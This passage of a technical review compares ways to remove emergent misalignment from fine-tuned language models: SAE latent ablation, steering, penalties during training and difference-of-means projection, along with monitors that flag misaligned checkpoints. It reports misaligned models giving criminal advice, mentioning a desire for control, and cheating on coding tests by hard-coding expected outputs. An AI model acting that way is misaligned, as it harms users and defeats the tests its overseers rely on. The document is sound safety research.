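Researchers can partly predict how strongly they will have to steer a latent from how similar its decoder direction is to others. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) took latents related to refusal and found the smallest multiple of each decoder direction that raised the refusal rate by 10 points. This multiple tended to be smaller for latents whose decoder directions had a higher average cosine with the 50 nearest ones. The rank correlation was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the strongest result, and about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

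Khan and colleagues' explanation is that steering is never perfectly targeted. If two decoder directions have cosine c, adding α of one also adds about αc along the other. This overlap helps the steering when latents with similar decoder directions promote the same behaviour. Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, but their explanation suggests that some would come from these latents, which may also affect other behaviours.

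It also suggests that a latent that is easy to steer with may be a poor target for ablation, because zeroing it leaves the helpful neighbouring latents as active as before.

The gradient-based attribution that Guo and colleagues studied is the better predictor of an ablation's effect. In one of their examples, the size of an edit was a poor guide to its effect. Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Zeroing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Zeroing the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit a quarter as large.

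The researchers then used each selection method to choose up to ten latents per task and ablated these on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, on every task in all four models. This advantage remained after the researchers divided each effect by the size of the edit. The attribution sets also had larger effects than sets chosen by differences in average activation on most tasks. If damage grows with the size of an edit, then better selection should achieve the same removal with less damage. But the experiments used tasks such as naming capitals and antonyms, and nobody has yet confirmed this for a trait.

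### Penalising latents during fine-tuning

The best figures on both trait removal and damage come from *BLOCK-EM*, which uses latents but doesn't ablate them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and looked for latents at layer 20 that had changed. They kept the 20 that could cause misalignment when added to the original model and reduce it when subtracted from the misaligned one.

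They then fine-tuned the original model again with an extra term in the loss. For a latent that misalignment had strengthened, the penalty at each token is

max(0, zᵢ − zᵢ⁰)²

where zᵢ⁰ is the latent's activation in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. For a latent that misalignment had weakened, the two activations swap places. The model can use all 20 latents as much as it did before. It pays only for moving them in the harmful direction.

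Varying the multiplier that sets the penalty's strength produces the trade-off curve needed for a matched comparison. Without the penalty, 40% of answers on held-out prompts were misaligned. A multiplier of 1,000 cut this to 21% with almost no incoherence. At 100,000, only 2.8% were misaligned, but 12% were incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 improved the trade-off a lot. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its starting level even under strong penalties.

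Ustaomeroglu and Qu also applied the 20 latents found with financial advice to fine-tuning in other domains. On average across six domains, the penalty with a multiplier of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93%, added 2.72 points of incoherence and reduced performance on the narrow task by a relative 4.14%. For a narrow task of giving bad advice, that reduction would take a model from bad advice on 80 of 100 test questions to about 77.

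This test is demanding because the model had to keep giving bad advice in one subject while behaving well elsewhere. The task figure is rather uncertain, though, because each domain had only 30 to 100 test questions. One variant of the method also seemed to improve performance on the narrow task by 40%, which suggests that this measure varies for reasons unrelated to damage.

The choice of latents mattered. Penalising random latents, or those whose activations had changed most, reduced misalignment partially at best. Penalising the selected latents also worked better than preventive steering, steering after training, a general penalty on changes to the model's output, and training prompts that explicitly asked for the bad behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu plotted each method's reduction in misalignment against how well the model still performed the narrow task, so here the methods can be compared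 at equal levels of one kind of damage.

To find out how misalignment comes back with longer training, researchers took a model in which it had returned and replaced its layer-20 activations with the original model's at each token it generated. The misalignment disappeared and the answers stayed coherent, so whatever caused it still passed through layer 20. A new search at that layer found other latents that could steer misalignment. Penalising these along with the original 20 kept the rate of misalignment lower, which shows that the original 20 covered only part of what could produce it.

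### More specific or only weaker

An ablation that does almost nothing will pass every test for side effects, so some latent ablations may look precise because they are weak. The clearest example of a weak effect comes from *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026), which studies calibration, or how well a model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. A common measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between the two.

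They chose 300 latents that were often active and whose activation correlated with correct answers, and ablated each one separately. The calibration error changed by 0.0125 percentage points on average. For the middle half of the latents, the change was between −0.005 and +0.028 points. Combining the most helpful latents into a steering vector didn't work either. With the top 128, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and the calibration error rose by 0.14.

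CORAL, the method Miao and colleagues propose, often cut the error by several points or more. It trains a small network to predict, from the whole activation, how far off the model's confidence in each answer is. They conclude that information about correctness is spread over many dimensions and that single latents don't capture it.

This is only partly a comparison of two interventions, because CORAL reads the activations to correct the answer probabilities and leaves the activations unchanged. Its success shows that the information is readable, but not that removing a dense direction would change the model's calibration. Calibration is also an unusual target, since there is no obvious reason for a dictionary to have a latent for it. For toxic characters, by contrast, Vetter and colleagues nearly eliminated misalignment in Gemma 2 by subtracting a single latent's direction.

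Still, feature splitting is a general reason to expect weak effects from zeroing one latent. Another is that the model can recover the same information from other tokens, where different latents represent it. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the assistant character and other personas, avoids ablation for both reasons. Steering doesn't have these problems because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

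Tiwari and colleagues found another reason when they ablated latents related to cheating on coding tests. They checked the result with a probe that distinguishes honest solutions from ones that hard-code the expected outputs. The ablation flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the SAE's reconstruction, but almost none on the actual activation. Someone who looked only at the reconstruction would have thought the ablation fairly strong.

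Weak ablations also make the comparison hard to run, because their side effects can be too small to measure. Suppose the first coordinate is the trait, the second is an unrelated ability, and the difference of means is slightly contaminated, with u = (0.8, 0.6). For an activation of (1, 0), fully projecting out u leaves (0.36, −0.48), which removes 64% of the trait but substantially disturbs the other ability. A group of latents that removed the same 64% and nothing else would leave (0.36, 0), a better result. But a single latent that carries a tenth of the trait leaves (0.9, 0), and a projection weakened to match it leaves (0.9, −0.075). The single latent is as specific as the group, but few benchmarks would detect the projection's side effect of 0.075.

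The experimenter therefore has to keep adding latents until ablating the group removes as much of the trait as the projection does, and ablating each added latent also removes its other effects. An intermediate option is to combine the chosen latents' decoder directions, weighted by their average activations, into a single vector, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* does for steering. Projecting out this vector would show whether the dictionary had filtered out parts of the difference-of-means vector that cause damage when removed.

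The best evidence that latents can be more specific for fine-tuned traits comes from comparing *BLOCK-EM* with Nadaf's projection during training. The penalty on 20 latents removed most of the misalignment, though less durably, and kept most of the narrow task, whereas the projection removed both completely. The penalty may have spared the task because it targeted the right latents, or only because it was weaker. Testing a projection with λ below 1, set to remove 93% of the misalignment in the same model, would help distinguish these explanations.

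## When the two methods point to different places

Zeroing a latent and projecting out a difference-of-means vector could each halve misalignment but correct different bad answers, and the directions they remove may barely overlap. To observe such a disagreement, someone has to run both ablations on the same model. OpenAI's researchers have published three findings that suggest the two targets would disagree, but they worked only with latents and steered with them instead of ablating them, so the disagreement is inferred. The only observed disagreement comes from a small, informal experiment.

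### A latent that fine-tuning suppresses

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes a variant of the search that found the toxic persona latent. This variant looked among the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The activity of latent #-1 fell furthest. Adding its direction to the misaligned models brought misalignment below 1% in all of them, and incoherence stayed below 1%. Every other latent that reduced misalignment this way made the answers less coherent.

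Latent #-1 appears to represent the model's usual assistant character. In web text, it responds to instructional, explanatory writing. In chats, it is most active on the last token of the marker that opens each assistant message, where it is also the most active latent. Adding its direction produces clear, practical advice, while subtracting it produces whimsical, abstract answers. Seven of the ten latents that best reduced misalignment, including this one, concern answering questions or giving advice.

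Lowering many of the best of these latents in the original GPT-4o did little to misalign it, whereas the toxic and sarcastic latents could both cause misalignment and suppress it. OpenAI therefore describes the toxic and sarcastic latents as drivers of misalignment and the assistant latents as protection against it.

A toy example shows how this could make the two ablations disagree. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents the toxic persona and the second represents the assistant persona. The original model's activation is (0, 5), the fine-tuned model's is (3, 1), and a model misbehaves whenever the first coordinate exceeds the second. Lowering the assistant coordinate by 4 in the original model gives (0, 1), which is still harmless. Raising it by 4 in the fine-tuned model gives (3, 5), which stops the misbehaviour. The difference of means, v = (3, −4), combines the gain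 in the toxic persona with the loss of the assistant persona.

| Edit to the fine-tuned model | Toxic | Assistant | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Zero the toxic latent | 0 | 1 | No |
| Project out v | 2.4 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Set the component along v to the original model's average | 0 | 5 | No |

Projecting out v moves both of the fine-tuned model's coordinates in the right direction, but not far enough, because it sets the component along v to 0, while the original model's component was −4. The same projection also moves the original model's average from (0, 5) to (2.4, 1.8). The two averages are now equal, as the equal-means theorem implies, but both models misbehave.

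Projection restores the assistant latent only slightly. Mean ablation can restore it fully, though this is closer to repairing the model than to removing something from it. It works only if the average comes from the original model, because the fine-tuned model's average already includes the drop in the latent's activation.

It isn't clear that GPT-4o works like this. Nobody has published a difference-of-means vector for these models, and a strong push towards the assistant persona might override misalignment even if losing that persona didn't cause it. A better test would raise latent #-1 only to its value in the original model and change nothing else. The suppression does seem general, since Vetter and colleagues saw it in all four of their open models.

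### One latent behind two traits

The "provocative" latent ranked first by attribution in both of Dupre la Tour and Mossing's models and had the strongest steering effect on both behaviours. Adding it to aligned models increased broad misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation (inappropriately endorsing users' beliefs) by 40%.

The latent responds to heated political argument and promotes words such as "outrage", "unacceptable" and "revolt". Steering with it makes answers aggressive and inflammatory. A tendency toward extreme responses could plausibly contribute to both malicious advice and excessive agreement.

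An experimenter who computed a separate difference of means for each trait might miss this common ingredient. Let p be the provocative direction, with length 1, and let the two vectors be

v₁ = p + q₁ and v₂ = p + q₂

where q₁ and q₂ contain whatever else differs in each case. If each has length 2 and all three directions are at right angles, the cosine between v₁ and v₂ is only 1/5. The traits look mostly separate. Projecting v₁ out of the second model's activations then leaves 80% of their provocative component, while zeroing the latent removes all of it.

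The overlap may be easier to see in real averages, since a shift along one of Chen and colleagues' persona vectors often also predicted a different trait. The averages for these two models could be quite similar, so comparing them would be an easy first check.

The attribution result makes this latent a better candidate for ablation than its steering effect alone would. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that a gradient identifies latents that *could* cause an answer, while attribution also requires the latent to be active when the model gives that answer. Testing the inference would require ablating v₁, v₂ and the provocative latent separately in each of the two models. If ablating the latent reduced both traits and ablating each vector mainly reduced its own trait, the two methods' results would support different conclusions about whether the traits have a common cause.

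### Misalignment profiles

A single misalignment score can hide this kind of disagreement, so Wang and colleagues also tested their models on a broader set of prompts and measured each type of misbehaviour separately. They call the results a misalignment profile.

In GPT-4o, the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire (#31) could cause factual errors. Models fine-tuned on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those fine-tuned on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended illegal actions less often than those trained on obviously wrong advice, and training on subtle errors tended to activate a latent for understatement (#249). No single latent produced the same pattern of behavior as any of the fine-tuned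 models.

Ablating one latent would therefore probably change the mix of bad behaviour as well as the amount. Suppose a model recommends crimes in 30% of its answers and makes factual errors in another 30%. Zeroing the toxic persona latent might stop all the criminal advice and none of the errors, while projecting out the difference-of-means vector might halve both. Either ablation would cut the total from 60% to 30%, so distinguishing their effects would require measuring each behaviour separately.

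Hallucination also complicates the comparison, because Wang and colleagues found that it increased after any fine-tuning, whether the data was harmful or not. A vector that runs from the original model to the misaligned one may include this general effect, so projecting out the vector could reduce errors unrelated to the trait. Subtracting the activations of a model fine-tuned on good data, instead of the original model's, would avoid much of this problem.

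Vetter and colleagues found that the three strongest latents in Gemma 2, an open model, also produced different kinds of misalignment on the same prompt: fantasies of being worshipped, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilisation. They suggest that subtracting a latent works best when the latent matches the mechanism behind that model's misalignment.

But a profile obtained by steering describes what a latent can do when an experimenter pushes it hard, and the fine-tuned model may use the latent much less. Steering with one jailbreak-persona latent in Gemma 3 27B could make 62% of answers misaligned, although fine-tuning never produced more than 35%.

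### Removing both from a medical model

In the informal experiment, a researcher removed both kinds of target from a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The difference-of-means vector came from running the original and fine-tuned models on the same medical prompts. The latent came from a crosscoder trained on both models. A judge graded the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced each answer.

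| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, difference of means removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, crosscoder latent removed | 1 | 4 | 31 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 attention heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |

Removing the difference of means helped somewhat, but removing the latent did not help. The researcher had found no latent specific to the misaligned model and had used the nearest candidate, which responded to chat formatting. So the result mainly shows that this crosscoder did not provide a good target. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts crosscoders to narrow fine-tuning, reports a latent that controls misalignment in models trained on narrowly harmful data, and another that controls refusal.

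The most successful edit copied the outputs of 17 attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) from the original model into the fine-tuned one while both read the same text, and used neither target. The researcher chose these heads by searching through 1,008 components, which were attention heads and slices of the MLP layers. The method extends earlier work on function vectors, in which researchers copied attention-head outputs from one prompt to another. Copying can restore activity that fine-tuning suppressed as well as remove activity that it added, which may be why it worked so much better than projection.

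The researcher also tested removing and adding the difference-of-means vector on 15 questions. Removing it from the fine-tuned model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6. Adding it to the original model lowered the number from 14 to 9, but adding a random vector of the same size lowered it to 12. The difference-of-means vector produced 2 unsafe answers and the random vector produced 1, so there is hardly any evidence that adding the difference of means reproduces the behaviour.

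Unlike the written answers, a multiple-choice test made adding the vector look like a complete success. The original model's preference for the safe option fell from +25.1 to −0.2 when the researcher added the vector, but only to +19.9 with the random direction.

Other experiments showed the opposite pattern. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, adding the misalignment latent to the original model had a strong effect, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned model worked less well. Nadaf's steering and ablation results showed the same asymmetry. However, the direction that Drake and Eberstadt transplanted between models had only a small effect.

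The results may differ partly because the experiments measured different things. The medical experiment graded medical answers, the kind of output that the fine-tuning taught, while the others measured misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. One direction might be enough to make a model sound malicious but not to make it give plausible, wrong medical advice. The medical experiment was also very small. It used one training run, and its addition test had so few questions that each answer counts for almost 7 percentage points.

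Another of the researcher's experiments supports the idea that an assistant persona is protective. Disabling a set of components that supported sycophancy, agreeableness and conscientiousness in a chat model raised its rate of psychopathic answers from 9% to 35% and its rate of narcissistic answers from 20% to 36%. This too was a single run with two-choice questions. But if the result holds up, lowering one assistant latent in GPT-4o may have had only a small effect because other latents still protected the model.

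### Detecting misalignment with each representation

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared mean-difference directions with an SAE for a different purpose, detecting misalignment during training. They extracted directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four open models before fine-tuning. Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A regression predicted the misalignment rate from these seven numbers.

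They tested the method on 468 checkpoints from datasets they hadn't used to fit the regression, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its misalignment rate exceeded 6%. The seven directions missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. The SAE missed 31.8 to 41.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, depending on the type of regression. A single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% but raised false alarms on 25.5% of the safe checkpoints.

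The difference of means clearly did better in this comparison, but the SAE was weak. It had 256 latents, less than a tenth of the number of coordinates in the activations, and was trained in seconds on a small sample. Nghiem and colleagues also averaged the activations before encoding them, which can hide a latent that is active on only some prompts. If a latent's encoder input is +3 on half the prompts and −5 on the rest, its average activation is 1.5, but encoding the average input of −1 gives zero.

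The good result also came largely from choosing relevant traits. Seven mean-difference directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, about as many as the SAE did. A fairer comparison would use seven latents chosen from a large dictionary for their effect on misalignment, as the toxic persona latent was.

In the Llama and Gemma models, harmless training on mathematics moved activations along the seven traits in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, though less far. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on dangerous and safe answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, yet misalignment stayed below 0.5% in every model trained on safe answers. A vector from the original model to a misaligned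 one may therefore mostly reflect the general effects of fine-tuning. If so, projecting it out could fail to remove the trait, or could succeed by undoing useful changes.

### Four possible outcomes

When an experimenter runs both ablations on one model, at matched strength and with good controls, each of the four possible outcomes has several explanations.

| What reduces the trait | Possible explanations |
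|---|---|
| Both ablations | The latents make up most of the difference of means; the trait needs two separate components at once; both edits disrupt something the behaviour relies on |
| Only the latent ablation | Topic or style dominates the difference of means; the trait uses several dissimilar latents that the average blurs together; projection to zero leaves a protective latent too weak |
| Only the mean-vector ablation | The experimenter missed some latents; part of the trait is in the reconstruction error; the encoder fails to activate the right latent |
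| Neither ablation | The trait has a backup route; it depends on other layers; what remains is still above a threshold; both targets are wrong |

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that, in a toy model, a latent's decoder direction can match a concept even though its encoder never activates when the concept is present. Zeroing such a latent does nothing, but projecting out its decoder direction might remove the trait. Missed latents are probably a more common problem than this encoder failure, because feature splitting can spread a trait across several latents.

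Even if both ablations succeed, they may not have removed the same thing. If a model needs both a malicious intention and a willingness to answer to give criminal advice, removing either one will stop the advice. Li's experiments with matched latents showed that a high cosine similarity between the two targets doesn't prove that the ablations removed the same thing either.

### A split-vector test

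Splitting the difference-of-means vector into two parts and ablating each one could distinguish many of these explanations. No published study seems to have done this for a fine-tuned trait, so what follows is a proposal. Mayne and colleagues mention a partial precedent in which removing seemingly irrelevant latents from a steering vector sometimes made it work better.

Let the columns of D be the decoder directions of the chosen latents, with no column a combination of the others. The part of v that these directions can express is

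v_in = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀv

and the rest is v_out = v − v_in. The inverse corrects for overlap between the latents. The two parts are at right angles, so |v|² = |v_in|² + |v_out|².

For example, let v = (3, 4, 12) and let the two chosen latents span the first two coordinates. Then v_in = (3, 4, 0) and v_out = (0, 0, 12). The latents account for only 25 of the 169 units of v's squared length, or 15%, but they could still carry the whole trait if the third coordinate encodes only the topic of the training data. Suppose an answer on another topic shows the trait and has activation (3, 4, 0). Projecting v out of that activation leaves 85% of the trait, while projecting out v_in leaves none.

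The experimenter would project out v_in alone, v_out alone, and then both. The main explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Without v_in | Without v_out | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen latents carry the trait | Large fall | Little change | Large fall |
| Missed latents or the reconstruction error carry it | Little change | Large fall | Large fall |
| Each part contributes separately | Partial fall | Partial fall | Roughly the sum |
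| Either part is enough | Little change | Little change | Large fall |
| The trait needs both parts | Large fall | Large fall | Large fall |
| The trait depends on neither part | Little change | Little change | Little change |

If v_out matters, a further split shows whether to blame the choice of latents or the dictionary. In the earlier decomposition v = Σ Δzᵢdᵢ + Δε, the chosen latents' contributions lie entirely within their own span, so they disappear from v_out. Writing P for D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ,

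v_out = (I − P) Σ Δzᵢdᵢ + (I − P)Δε

where the sum now covers only the latents that the experimenter didn't choose. Ablating the first term tests for missed latents, and ablating the second tests for trait content that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The weights Δzᵢ should come from encoding the two sets of examples separately, as Mayne and colleagues suggest.

If removing v_in does little, the experimenter should also try projecting out the latents' entire span, because individual answers may lie far from their average, as in the earlier example of a trait with two latents. If the trait falls sharply when the entire span is removed but not when only v_in is removed, that would suggest the answers do vary in this way.

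Suppressed latents need another variant, which sets each component to the original model's average instead of zero. In the toy model with the toxic and assistant personas, if the experimenter chose only the toxic latent, v_in is (3, 0) and v_out is (0, −4). Projecting out v_out turns the fine-tuned activation (3, 1) into (3, 0), which removes what was left of the assistant persona. Restoring that component to the original average gives (3, 5) and stops the misbehaviour. If misalignment rises after the projection but falls after the restoration, v_out probably contains something protective.

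The latents have to come from a separate set of examples, and the experimenter should choose them by attribution or by their measured effects. Choosing them for their similarity to v would make v_in large by construction. Using too many latents would also inflate v_in, because 3,584 independent decoder directions would span the whole activation space of Qwen2.5-7B and leave nothing in v_out. Ten random directions would capture about 0.3% of v's squared length on average, a baseline for judging the split.

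Each ablation also needs a control that removes other directions the model uses about as much as the target, and test prompts that separate the topic from the trait. A misalignment profile, with a separate score for each kind of misbehavior, would be more useful here than a single score. If removing v_in stopped the criminal advice and removing v_out stopped the factual errors, each ablation would have removed a different part of the trait.
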